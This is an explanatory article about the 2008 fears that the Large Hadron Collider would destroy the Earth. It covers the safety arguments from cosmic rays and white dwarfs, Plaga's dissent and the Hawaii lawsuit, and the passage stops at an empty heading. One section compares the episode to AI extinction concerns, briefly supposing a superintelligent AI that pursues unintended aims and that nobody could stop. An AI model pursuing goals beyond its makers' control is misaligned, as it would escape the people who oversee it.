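# The Large Hadron Collider doomsday fears as a precedent for AI extinction concerns

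## What people feared from the collider and how the alarm spread

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is the world's largest and most powerful particle accelerator. It is in a 27-kilometre circular tunnel that crosses the French-Swiss border near Geneva. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, which answers to its member states, built it between 1998 and 2008 and first sent protons all the way round on 10 September 2008. In the months before, some people came to believe that the machine would destroy the Earth, most often by making a black hole that would swallow it. CERN published safety reviews, critics went to court and lost, and the collider ran, with long breaks for repairs and upgrades, until June 2026. Some people now treat the episode as a precedent for claims that advanced AI could kill everyone.

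### What the machine does

Two beams of protons, the particles at the centre of hydrogen atoms, travel round the ring in opposite directions at almost the speed of light. Superconducting magnets, cooled to 1.9 degrees above absolute zero, bend their paths. The beams cross at four points, where some of the protons collide. For about a month in a typical year, CERN uses lead nuclei instead. A collision turns energy of motion into new particles, most of which decay almost at once, and large detectors record the debris. Physicists wanted the machine mainly to test the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, and to look for its missing piece, the Higgs boson.

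Physicists measure the energies in teraelectronvolts (TeV). One TeV is only about the energy of a flying mosquito, but a collision packs it into a space far smaller than a proton. The design called for 7 TeV per beam, or 14 TeV per head-on collision. The previous record holder, the Tevatron in the United States, had reached 0.98 TeV per beam.

### The feared catastrophes

A black hole is a region where so much mass sits in so little space that nothing, not even light, can escape. For a mass M, its radius is r = 2GM/c², where G is the strength of gravity and c is the speed of light. For the energy of one 14 TeV collision, this radius is about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰ metres. A collision at that energy can squeeze matter into roughly 10⁻²⁰ metres, so under the ordinary theory of gravity the LHC falls short of making a black hole by about thirty powers of ten.

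The LHC might be able to make microscopic black holes if space has more than three dimensions. In some theories, gravity spreads into extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed, which would make it far stronger at very short distances than the ordinary theory predicts. A microscopic black hole might then form at energies of a few TeV, and under favourable assumptions the LHC could make about one per second.

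Most physicists expected any black hole the collider made to vanish immediately. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation, and that small ones do it fastest. In ordinary space a hole of mass M has temperature T = ħc³/(8πGMk), where the other symbols are constants, so lighter holes are hotter, and a hole's lifetime is proportional to the cube of its mass. The LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), five physicists including Ellis and Giudice, wrote CERN's main answer to the fears in 2008. They expected a microscopic black hole to decay before it reached the detectors. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation, so some people feared that a hole might not evaporate. It might instead settle inside the Earth, swallow atoms one after another and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

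Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter made of about equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks. Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks, and the strange quark normally decays in a fraction of a second. Some theorists have suggested, however, that a lump containing all three kinds might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. To destroy the Earth, a strangelet would have to be both stable and negatively charged. A positive one would repel nuclei, which are also positive, but a negative one would attract them, convert them to strange matter and grow until it had converted the whole Earth. This worry was mostly about collisions of heavy nuclei.

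Vacuum decay was the most sweeping idea. Empty space, which physicists call the vacuum, may not be in its lowest possible energy state, just as a ball can rest in a hollow halfway down a hillside. A violent enough collision might then knock a tiny region into a lower state. If the resulting bubble were large enough to survive, it would expand at close to the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. Inside it, particles and forces would be different, so atoms as they exist now would fall apart. The LSAG also considered magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, which in some theories can break up protons, but these never got much public attention.

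### From Brookhaven to the black-hole papers

The alarm began over a different machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which collides nuclei such as gold. In March 1999 *Scientific American* ran an enthusiastic article about it, "A Little Big Bang", with talk of phenomena theorists had not yet imagined. According to *ALICE and the Apocalypse*, an essay on particle accelerators in science fiction, a reader named Walter Wagner asked in the July issue whether RHIC might make a small black hole that would sink to the Earth's centre and swallow the planet within minutes. He added that his own calculations ruled this out but might be wrong.

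The magazine had Frank Wilczek, a Princeton physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize, write the reply. He dismissed the black holes, but while trying to calm people he introduced a second doomsday scenario, strangelets. He compared them to ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. He called the strangelet scenario implausible too. A *Sunday Times* article on 18 July carried the story to Britain, and American papers followed. Brookhaven's director convened four physicists, Wilczek among them, who reported on 28 September that RHIC was safe. Wagner's lawsuits in San Francisco and New York failed, and RHIC started up in 2000.

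At that stage black holes were the easier fear to dismiss, since RHIC plainly lacked the energy to make them. That changed in 2001, when the physicists Stephen Giddings and Scott Thomas worked out what extra dimensions would mean for colliders and concluded in a paper that the LHC could be a black hole factory. They meant this as good news, because it would let experimenters study gravity directly. After the paper appeared online, a reporter asked Giddings what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate through Hawking radiation. *ALICE and the Apocalypse* describes how the question led to a second paper, with an answer drawn from natural collisions in space, and a warning to colleagues that journalists read their preprints.

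CERN published a first safety study of the LHC in 2003. In March 2005, a BBC article implied that the physicist Horaţiu Năstase thought RHIC had already made black holes, but his papers claimed only that similar mathematics described black holes and what RHIC produced. The 2006 television film *The Black Hole* opened with a caption about a 1999 panel of physicists who had judged a collider black hole impossible, followed by the line "They were wrong."

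### The critics and the summer of 2008

On 21 March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. Accounts of Wagner's background differ. *ALICE and the Apocalypse* describes him as a lawyer with a degree in biology and a minor in physics. Computerworld's *MIT physicist gets death threat over collider experiment* describes one of the plaintiffs, evidently Wagner, as a retired nuclear safety officer, and Dacey's *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth* (2010) calls him a high-school physics teacher. These descriptions could all be true. Physik Journal (2008), the German physicists' magazine, called him a self-appointed nuclear physicist.

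The third prominent critic, Otto Rössler, had more standing as a scientist. He was a theoretical chemist at the University of Tübingen and a pioneer of chaos theory. Rössler argued that a black hole inside the Earth could grow exponentially. According to *Physicists Collide with Doomsayers* (2008), a post on a photonics news site, he expected the world to end within four years of the switch-on. He led a group that applied to the European Court of Human Rights in August. None of the three was a particle physicist. That month, however, a German astrophysicist, Rainer Plaga, argued that the safety studies had not ruled out a possible danger from black holes.

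In Germany, Rössler's warnings got official attention. Lübbert (2008), in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*, examined the black-hole question for the German parliament's research service, finishing on 30 June and revising the paper on 5 September. KET, the committee that represents the country's particle physicists, issued *Der LHC ist sicher* (2008) ("The LHC is safe") on 1 August, naming Rössler and ruling out a black hole that could swallow the Earth. The tabloid *Bild* still asked whether researchers were about to sink the Earth in a black hole, as Der Spiegel's *Ein Urknall auf Erden* (2008) noted. Meanwhile, a campaign called Citizens Against the Large Hadron Collider was recruiting online. According to LHC Awareness (2008), in *CERN Black Hole Generator Online Soon*, it aimed to use legal action to keep the machine off until further safety tests were done.

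By early September 2008 the story was widely reported. Johnston (2008) wrote on 5 September in *LHC fever hits the UK* that BBC Radio 4 was giving a whole day of programmes to the switch-on, and that a former head of CERN had promised listeners to its morning news show that they would not turn into "strange goo". The same day CERN (2008) announced that a peer-reviewed journal had published its new safety report. Even so, there were headlines such as "Will the world end on Wednesday?", which The Irish Times quoted in *Science fact or fiction?*

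Physicists were losing patience by then. In a magazine interview quoted by the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Brian Cox, a particle physicist at Manchester who often appeared on British television, blamed the doomsday talk on "a small group of nutters". His remark is unlikely to have reassured anyone who was worried.

### Letters, threats and the first beam

Frightened people phoned and wrote to the scientists. Discover's *Letter to LHC scientists you are evil and dangerous* describes tearful callers who begged CERN's press office to stop, and emails that asked for a promise that the world would still be there the following week. The New York Sun's *Scientists Get Death Threats Over Big Bang Experiment* adds that some callers feared earthquakes and tsunamis. Much of this coverage goes back to one newspaper, the *Daily Telegraph*, so the number of articles is a poor guide to the number of threats.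 The best-supported case is Wilczek's. A spokeswoman for MIT, where he had since moved, told Computerworld that campus and city police knew of death threats against him.

The fear also reached people who had no way to judge whether it was justified. On 9 September a Romanian political party demonstrated in Bucharest to demand a halt to the experiment. In the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, a 16-year-old girl reportedly took her own life on 10 September, distressed by doomsday predictions on a television news channel.

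At 10:28 that Wednesday morning, a beam of protons completed its first lap, and in the afternoon another went round the other way. Hackers calling themselves the Greek Security Team broke into a CERN website at about the same time and left a message, according to Physics Today's *Hackers attack Large Hadron Collider* (2008). Dacey reported that John Ellis, the CERN theorist and LSAG member, later told an audience that many viewers had probably tuned in only to see whether they would be "blown to smithereens".

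Those who tuned in on 10 September had picked the wrong day, because the beams did not collide with each other. Scientific American's *LHC to switch on early tomorrow amid death threats* had explained the evening before that CERN expected the first head-on collisions at 10 TeV only six to eight weeks later. The switch-on therefore did not test any of the fears, and at least some believers understood this. The Society Pages, a sociology site, published the observation that most believers expected disaster later, when the experiments became more sophisticated.

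### How many people believed it

The best evidence is a New Zealand poll from September 2008, before the collider broke down, in which UMR Research asked 750 adults how closely they had followed the story. NZ Herald reported that 53 per cent had followed it moderately to very closely, and that 27 per cent of those were moderately to very concerned about a black hole ending the world. That is about 14 per cent of the whole sample, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Science Media Centre's *Kiwis surveyed on the Large Hadron Collider* gives the same breakdown. Curia's *Hadron Collider* (2008) lists the 27 per cent as if it applied to everyone, which would nearly double the share, and adds that 8 per cent were very concerned. The lower figure fits better with NZ Herald's summary of "more than 10 per cent".

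Some reported figures are much higher. *ALICE and the Apocalypse* cites a book that says 66 per cent of respondents in a BBC poll and 61 per cent in an AOL poll thought the LHC too dangerous to switch on. Neither figure comes with a sample size or a method. They look like website votes, which anyone can join and worried people are more likely to, so they shouldn't carry much weight. Active opposition was small. One online petition against the LHC aimed for 5,000 signatures and closed with around 1,400.

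The worry seems to have faded since. EPJ's *Identifying origins of anti-science sentiments for large-scale research projects* (2026) summarises a survey of about 10,000 people on a proposed successor to the LHC. Two thirds would support paying for it through taxes. Those who refused cited their own finances, better uses for the money, or distrust of publicly funded science and international bodies. The summary doesn't list fear of the machine as a reason.

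### The breakdown, the restart and the years since

The LHC did have a serious accident within days of starting up. On 19 September 2008 a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused an arc, which broke open the vessel holding liquid helium. About six tonnes of helium escaped, tearing ten-tonne magnets from their mountings. The accident damaged 53 magnets and shut the collider down for 14 months. Eighteen months earlier, a magnet support had snapped in a pressure test because of a simple design error. Neither failure had anything to do with black holes, but four engineering reviews had missed the design error, which shows that expert review can overlook even basic mistakes.

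Beams circulated again on 20 November 2009, and the first collisions followed three days later. Around that time, CERN's director for research, Sergio Bertolucci, added to the alarm by speculating to reporters that the machine might briefly open a door to another dimension. Conspiracy sites were still repeating the remark years later.

CERN then raised the energy per beam to 3.5 TeV in March 2010, 4 TeV in 2012, 6.5 TeV in 2015 and 6.8 TeV in 2022, just short of the original design. By 2012 physicists had data from more than six quadrillion collisions, and in July of that year they announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. Rössler's four years ran out in 2012, or in late 2013 if the count starts from the first collisions.

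As of October 2026 the collider is off. CERN ended its final run on 29 June and began a shutdown in which crews will dismantle 1.2 kilometres of the accelerator and install new equipment. Ware (2026) also reported the closure in *CERN shuts down Large Hadron Collider until 2030*. The rebuilt machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, should start in 2030. The upgrade should raise luminosity, a measure of how many collisions the beams produce, to as much as ten times the original design. It increases the number of collisions far more than the energy of each one.

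### Why people set AI beside it

The AI extinction concern is the claim that advanced AI could kill all humans. It applies above all to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The worry is that such a system might pursue aims its makers never intended and that nobody could stop it. As with the collider in 2008, people warn that a new technology could end everything, most of those best placed to judge the warning work in the field building it, and the work goes ahead without a public vote. People who think the AI warnings are overblown can point out that the collider did not destroy the world. Martin Rees, a British cosmologist who has written about both, discussed them in an interview with Saplakoglu (2018), in *No, Particle Accelerators Will Not Destroy the Planet, But Humans Might*. He thought the collider question was reasonable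 to ask but not a serious worry, because cosmic rays, fast particles from space, already collide at higher energies without harm. He urged more care where there is no such natural evidence, as with gene editing. An AI takeover worried him less than it worries some people because, he argued, machines have not been through the Darwinian struggle that made humans aggressive. He had no evidence comparable to the cosmic rays to check this prediction about how machines would behave.

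## How physicists argued that the collider was safe

CERN's safety case started from the same comparison with cosmic rays that Rees made. That comparison provides most of the argument on vacuum decay and magnetic monopoles. Black holes required a much longer argument, because one made by a cosmic ray would race through the Earth, while one made by the collider might stay inside it.

CERN's management first asked a panel of outside experts, the LHC Safety Study Group, whether the collider was safe. The panel reported in 2003 that it saw no basis for any conceivable threat. As the switch-on approached, the management asked the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG) to update that work, and Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, reached the same conclusion. Their results on black holes come from a much longer calculation by Giddings and Mangano (2008),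 in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Giddings had co-written one of the 2001 papers that predicted black holes at the LHC. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN theorist, was a member of the LSAG.

### The cosmic-ray calculation

Cosmic rays are mostly protons and heavier atomic nuclei. When one hits a proton in the atmosphere, the target is practically at rest, and the energy available for making new particles is roughly

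collision energy ≈ √(2 × cosmic-ray energy × proton rest energy)

A proton's rest energy, the energy equivalent of its mass, is about 0.94 × 10⁹ electronvolts (eV). For a ray of 10¹⁷ eV, the product under the root is about 1.9 × 10²⁶, and its square root is about 1.4 × 10¹³ eV, or 14 TeV, which is the LHC's design collision energy.

The energy available in a cosmic-ray collision grows only with the square root of the ray's energy. A ray of 10¹⁷ eV carries 100,000 TeV, but nearly all of that goes into the forward motion of the debris. In the LHC, two protons of equal energy collide head on, so all their energy is available. The most energetic rays on record have about 10²⁰ eV, which by the same formula gives roughly 430 TeV, some thirty times the LHC's design energy.

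Ellis and colleagues then estimated that each of the two main detectors would have about a billion proton collisions per second for about ten million seconds a year, or around 10¹⁷ in total over the life of the experiments. Cosmic rays of 10¹⁷ eV or more arrive at a measured rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second, which is less than one every 600,000 years for a given square centimetre. But the Earth has about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres of surface, so roughly 250,000 such rays arrive every second, and more than 3 × 10²² have arrived in 4.5 billion years. The Earth alone has therefore already undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes.

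The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic rays striking it have produced the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes. With 10¹¹ stars in the galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies in the visible universe, the total is about 10³¹, and the universe completes the equivalent of another 3 × 10¹³ every second.

These figures are rough, but the margin is wide enough to allow for large errors. For example, physicists aren't certain what the cosmic rays consist of. A nucleus shares its energy among its protons and neutrons, so if the rays are heavy nuclei, fewer of the individual collisions reach 14 TeV. Giddings and Mangano put the Earth's lifetime total at about 10²² divided by the number of protons and neutrons in each nucleus. Even if every ray were an iron nucleus, which has 56, that leaves nearly 2 × 10²⁰ collisions, well over a thousand times the LHC's total. The planned increase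 in the collider's luminosity wouldn't eliminate that margin either.

The count also doesn't require anyone to understand the danger in advance. Any process that high-energy collisions set off, including one that no theorist has thought of, should already have become apparent. This holds only if natural and artificial collisions have the same consequences.

This condition clearly holds for vacuum decay. A bubble of lower-energy vacuum would spread wherever it started, so a dangerous collision anywhere in the visible universe would have consumed large parts of it billions of years ago. The condition holds almost as well for magnetic monopoles, because their strong magnetic charge would stop them inside the Earth. The 2003 study had also calculated that a monopole capable of destroying protons would destroy only about a microgram of matter before leaving the planet.

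Strangelets needed more argument, because a fast one might break up on its way through matter. Ellis and colleagues mainly argued that the LHC would be less likely to produce them than RHIC. A strangelet should hold together about as strongly as an ordinary nucleus, so it would fall apart at tens of billions of degrees. RHIC's collisions reached about 1.6 trillion degrees, and the physicists compared the odds of making a strangelet there to those of making an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and would have fewer protons and neutrons in the same volume to form one.

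Physicists also pointed out that the Moon has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei in cosmic rays have been hitting iron in its surface for billions of years without destroying it. This argument relies on the assumption that iron collisions behave like collisions of gold or lead, and on an assumption about how fast strangelets would leave the collision. RHIC's later measurements with copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, supported both assumptions.

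### Why the comparison is incomplete for black holes

The products of a cosmic-ray collision keep most of the ray's motion. Giddings and Mangano show that a black hole of mass M, made when a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, must have an energy of at least M²/2m, where m is the proton's mass. For a black hole of 14 TeV, that is about 10⁵ TeV, or about 7,500 times its rest energy. It would travel at very nearly the speed of light and, if it hardly interacted with matter, would pass through the Earth in about a twentieth of a second.

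At the LHC the two beams' momenta roughly cancel, so a black hole could come out slowly. Most would still exceed the 11 kilometres per second needed to escape the Earth's gravity, because the quarks and gluons that collide inside the protons rarely have equal momenta, but a small share might be slow enough to stay. If the fast black holes made by cosmic rays pass straight through the Earth, its survival is no evidence about those that stay. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge this difference in their report.

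The reply has several layers, each of which assumes that the one before it has failed.

### Decay and electric charge

The first argument is that a microscopic black hole should decay almost immediately. Hawking radiation is one reason to expect this. A more general reason is that quantum mechanics allows any decay that no conservation law forbids. If two quarks can make a black hole, the hole has no conserved property that ordinary particles lack, so it should be able to turn back into ordinary particles. Giddings and Mangano estimate that this would take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

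Physicists acknowledge weaknesses in the theory that black holes evaporate. Hawking's original derivation uses assumptions that apparently do not hold, and physicists still disagree about the details. But theorists have since reached the same result in other ways. William Unruh, who had questioned the derivation, called it "shaky" but thought the effect "almost certainly right".

Even if black holes do not decay, most would start out with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. A charged black hole loses energy to the atoms it passes, as any charged particle does, and physicists understand this process very well. Using the known behaviour of muons, heavier relatives of the electron, Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop a singly charged black hole of up to about 7 TeV. The Sun would stop one well above 100 TeV.

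If stable, charged black holes could form, billions of them would have collected in the Earth and the Sun by now. Both still exist, so either such holes do not form or they do no harm.

The remaining worry is a black hole that is stable and has lost its charge. A charged black hole can neutralise itself by the Schwinger mechanism, in which its intense electric field creates pairs of particles and one of each pair cancels some of the charge. This relies on quantum principles very similar to those behind Hawking radiation. If those principles hold, the hole should evaporate, and if they fail, it should keep its charge, in which case the Sun would have trapped holes like it. Nobody has produced a consistent theory in which a black hole neutralises but does not evaporate, but Giddings and Mangano concede that present knowledge doesn't strictly rule it out. They spend most of their paper on this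 case.

### How fast a trapped black hole would grow

A neutral, stable black hole would interact only through gravity. If it passed through the Earth at high speed, it would interact significantly with about one particle, so neither the Earth nor the Sun could stop it. The simple cosmic-ray argument therefore fails in this case, and physicists had to consider how quickly a slow black hole from the LHC would grow if the Earth captured it.

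The growth rate depends on how wide a path the hole sweeps clear:

dM/dt = π r² ρ v

Here r is the distance within which the hole captures matter, ρ is the density of the surroundings and v is the relative speed. At first r is much smaller than an atom, and the hole can capture a nucleus only if its gravity overcomes the electric forces that bind the nucleus to the material around it. Once r exceeds the size of an atom, matter flows in like a fluid, and the speed of sound in the material limits the flow.

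The number of dimensions determines whether a black hole's growth takes thousands of years or billions. Gravity is strong only at distances shorter than the size of the extra dimensions, and beyond that it is as weak as usual. With two extra dimensions (six in total, counting time), that size could be about half a millimetre. With three it is a few millionths of a millimetre, and with seven it is a few times the width of a proton. The smaller the extra dimensions, the sooner only ordinary gravity is left to pull matter into the hole, and something so light grows very slowly that way.

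Giddings and Mangano chose assumptions that made a black hole grow inside the Earth as fast as was plausible, such as that it absorbs everything it captures and that the Earth's interior flows freely. The table gives the times that follow from their equations, including those for white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth.

| Dimensions, counting time | Growth inside the Earth | Growth inside a white dwarf |
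|---|---|---|
| 5, in the most dangerous case | about 300,000 years | about 16 years |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years or more | a few thousand years at most |
| 7 | 6 to 94 billion years | about 80 million years at most |
| 8 or more | tens to hundreds of billions of years | the heaviest holes would pass through |

With seven or more dimensions, the Sun would have burned out, or nearly so, before a black hole endangered the Earth. With five or six, the black hole would still take a long time by human standards, but Giddings and Mangano called these times "too short to provide comfortable constraints", so slow growth was not enough to settle those cases.

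### The evidence from dead stars

White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. At the Earth's density, such a hole would travel roughly three million kilometres through matter before slowing down. The distance is about one and a half kilometres at the density of a white dwarf's core, and less than a tenth of a millimetre in a neutron star, which is denser still.

A slowed hole must still drop below the star's escape velocity to be trapped. Giddings and Mangano compared the amount of matter a hole must pass through to slow that much with the amount along a white dwarf's diameter. In six dimensions, a 14 TeV hole needs about half the amount along the diameter of a white dwarf of one solar mass. In seven dimensions, the heaviest holes need a star of slightly more than 1.1 solar masses.

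The argument also requires that enough cosmic rays hit the stars. A strong magnetic field makes a cosmic ray radiate away its energy before it lands, so only white dwarfs with weak fields, below a few hundred thousand gauss, are good evidence. Even if all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, such a star should have trapped more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years, any one of which would be enough to destroy it.

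Astronomers have found white dwarfs that meet these conditions. Giddings and Mangano list one, WD0346-011, that has 1.25 times the Sun's mass and is about 100 million years old. Other white dwarfs are more than a billion years old. The margin looks thin for the heaviest black holes in seven dimensions, which could take up to 80 million years to consume a solar-mass star, but these pose little threat because they would need far more than 10 billion years to consume the Earth.

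Together, the two arguments cover every distance at which gravity might return to its ordinary strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, white dwarfs should already have disappeared. Both arguments apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

Neutron stars provide a further check because they would stop any black hole, but their strong magnetic fields screen out many of the cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutrinos, which have no charge and so are not deflected by magnetic fields. They also considered neutron stars with a companion star, since cosmic rays could hit the companion and send black holes into the neutron star.

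This conclusion applies only at the LHC's energy, so a more powerful collider needs a new calculation. A cosmic ray needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV to match a 100 TeV collider, fifty times as much as for the LHC. Rays of that energy are a few thousand times rarer. If the new collider made as many collisions as the LHC, cosmic rays would have repeated its programme on Earth only a few dozen times, compared with a hundred thousand times for the LHC. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, redid the analysis for a proposed collider of this kind. They identified which numbers of dimensions would let a black hole grow dangerously within the solar system's lifetime, added natural sources of black holes that earlier work had left out, and ruled out stable charged holes.

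### The changing rationale

In 1999, when the Brookhaven panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found "no reason to delay" RHIC, physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. After predictions in 2001 that the LHC might make them, physicists argued instead that any black hole would evaporate, and the 2003 study relied on this. By 2008 they were considering what would happen if a black hole did not evaporate, and the survival of dense stars such as white dwarfs became their main argument for safety.

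In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) traced the reasoning from the "foreseeable future" argument to the white dwarf argument and objected that the grounds for confidence kept changing while the confidence only grew. He wrote for judges, who cannot check the physics themselves and for whom, he said, "trustworthiness is in short supply". He proposed that a court in such a case should ask whether the scientists had made mistakes within their theory, whether the theory itself might be defective, and whether there had been credulity, neglect or bias.

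The LSAG repeated the 2003 conclusion, "no basis for any conceivable threat", word for word, although the argument for it was different by then. Outsiders may fairly wonder whether any finding would have changed the conclusion.

The physicists reply that they added reasons and withdrew none. The 1999 assurance was correct for ordinary gravity, and only the speculative theories with extra dimensions raised a new possibility. The argument from decay also stands. Giddings and Mangano first defend it, then assume it is false in order to carry out what they call "an independent check".

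That answer works better for 2008 than for 2003. In 2003, anyone who doubted Hawking radiation could point to the difference in velocity between natural and artificial black holes, and nobody had yet worked through the case of a neutral, stable black hole. The full calculation appeared in June 2008, three months after Wagner and Sancho sued and less than three months before the first beam. The critics asked a reasonable question before the physicists had a complete answer, though that answer went against them.

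### Plaga's objection

Rainer Plaga, the astrophysicist who challenged the safety studies that August, accepted nearly all of this. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, Plaga (2008) calls the Giddings and Mangano paper excellent and disputes none of its technical conclusions. He objects to its starting assumptions, which cover only black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never evaporate. Plaga proposed an intermediate case, a hole that radiates weakly while it is small and more strongly as it grows.

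He took the idea from a 2002 model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms. In ordinary gravity, a black hole's radiated power falls as its mass rises, in proportion to 1/M². In their model, the power instead rises in proportion to M below a critical mass. A newly formed black hole would then radiate so weakly that it could last for seconds, long enough to start growing.

In Plaga's example, a hole trapped in the Earth grows to about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. By then its radiation pushes incoming matter away strongly enough to limit how much falls in, a balance astronomers call the Eddington limit. The hole stops growing and turns everything it swallows into radiation, at about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is 1,300 times the heat flowing from the Earth's interior, and equivalent to a major thermonuclear explosion every second. If the hole came to rest near the surface, it would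 devastate the area around CERN.

In this scenario, the survival of white dwarfs would not show that the Earth is safe. A white dwarf with such a black hole in its core would give off only about a ten-thousandth more heat than normal, and the hole would take far longer than the star's present age to consume it. The star would look normal, but a hole of this kind would destroy the Earth, which is much more fragile.

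Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). They calculated that a black hole of the size Plaga assumed, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, would emit a tenth of a microwatt of standard radiation. His figure was about 10²³ times larger. They traced the discrepancy to his use of a formula from ordinary gravity, in which a black hole of a given mass is far smaller. The formula doesn't apply at the size he assumed. They also pointed out that his scenario was supposed to suppress Hawking radiation but had enhanced it instead.

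In a revised version, Plaga answered that he had never used the standard calculation. He had used the Casadio and Harms formula, and had needed the ordinary-gravity formula only to fix its value at the critical mass. He thought the reply simply insisted on the conventional theory without saying why the alternative must be wrong. His answer deals with the charge that he misapplied a formula, but it doesn't resolve the weakest point in his scenario, which is why a hole that starts out much fainter than a standard one should end up so much brighter than a standard one of the same size.

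In January 2009 Casadio and Harms, with Sergio Fabi, took up the question themselves in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*. They followed the mass and momentum of a black hole step by step as it moved through the Earth. With a critical mass below about 100 kilograms, which covers every value they thought realistic, the hole only shrank. When they set the critical mass at 1,000 kilograms, it grew for about a billionth of a second, to some 10⁻²¹ kilograms, then evaporated after travelling less than a centimetre. They concluded that catastrophic growth "is not possible" in their model, but confirmed that such holes would last much longer than other models predict.

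Plaga was not satisfied, and the arithmetic supports him on one point. The result holds only if the critical mass is below about 13,000 kilograms, and in the model that mass grows with the square of the length at which gravity starts to depart from Newton's law. Casadio and colleagues used a length of a thousandth of a millimetre as their example, but experiments had excluded only lengths above 44 thousandths. At 44 thousandths, the critical mass would be almost 2,000 times larger, or more than 100,000 kilograms. Plaga could fairly say that Casadio and colleagues had given no reason to rule out the lengths in between.

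Even so, showing that a black hole might grow does not show that it is dangerous, because a hole that grows freely would also consume white dwarfs. Plaga's argument requires a hole that grows and then shines brightly enough to stop growing. If its radiation is as weak as Giddings and Mangano calculated, nothing stops the growth, and the survival of old white dwarfs is evidence against such a hole. His argument therefore depends on the power figure that they rejected.

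Plaga's second objection did not depend on the power figure, and their reply left it unanswered. They had assumed that a black hole must have at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because the usual equations are unreliable below that. Plaga objected that lighter holes might still form. Nobody could say how these would behave, and they might interact too weakly for a white dwarf to stop them. This is a gap in the evidence from dense stars, but it matters only if such holes also lose their charge and do not decay.

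Plaga suggested that CERN take precautions rather than abandon the collider. He proposed raising the energy in steps of about a factor of two, checking for signs of danger before each increase, analysing more of the collisions, and interrupting the beams if the detectors recorded anything that looked like a long-lived black hole. CERN began its main programme in 2010 at 3.5 TeV per beam, half the design energy, because of technical problems with the machine rather than in response to his proposal.

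## What the courts decided and what they left undecided

Plaga could only recommend precautions. Anyone who wanted to force CERN to take them, or to keep the collider off, needed a government or a court. Between 2008 and 2012, opponents brought cases in Hawaii, Zurich, Cologne, Karlsruhe and Strasbourg, and lost them all. Most of the judges never assessed the physics, often because the plaintiffs had sued a party that didn't control the collider or that the court had no power over.

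### The Hawaii lawsuit

Wagner and Sancho, who represented themselves, sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the American accelerator laboratory Fermilab, and CERN. They alleged that strangelets, a black hole or magnetic monopoles from the collider could destroy the Earth. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii noted that their complaint gave no legal basis for an American court to hear the case. She considered the only available basis, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

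NEPA requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. If the American share of the LHC counted as such an action, the agencies should have written one. Even if the plaintiffs had won on this point, the law would have required only a pause while the agencies wrote the statement, as Johnson pointed out.

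Gillmor had to consider how much of the project the US government had paid for and how much control it had. It had contributed $531 million of the stated $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 per cent. In earlier cases, courts had found 10 per cent, 6 per cent and 1.6 per cent too little. She refused to count money the agencies had budgeted for running the collider, because they had not yet spent it. As for control, the United States was a non-voting observer on CERN's council. Wagner and Sancho disputed this at the hearing on 2 September but produced no written evidence.

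On 26 September 2008 she dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. She did not rule on the government's other arguments, which were that the plaintiffs lacked standing, that no order from her could help them, and that they had sued too late.

The judge had the LSAG's report, which the Department of Energy had submitted, and a brief from three physicists, Sheldon Glashow, Richard Wilson and Wilczek. At first she refused the brief because nothing showed that they had been involved in writing it, but she accepted it once they supplied affidavits. Her reasoning did not depend on whether the collider was safe. She wrote that the suit reflected "disagreement among scientists" and that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not passed NEPA so that people could hold that debate in federal court. She quoted a 1983 Supreme Court decision that called the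 "political process" the right place for policy disagreements.

By then the helium accident had stopped the machine. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported that Sancho still called the suit "an unbelievable success" because it had "put the collider issue on the intellectual agenda". He also claimed that it had pressured CERN into a safety study. James Gillies, a CERN spokesman, called that claim "absolute nonsense" and said the reviews had come first. CERN set up the LSAG in 2007, before the suit was filed in March 2008, which mostly supports Gillies. But the group finished its report three months after the suit, so the suit may have influenced the final version.

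### The appeal

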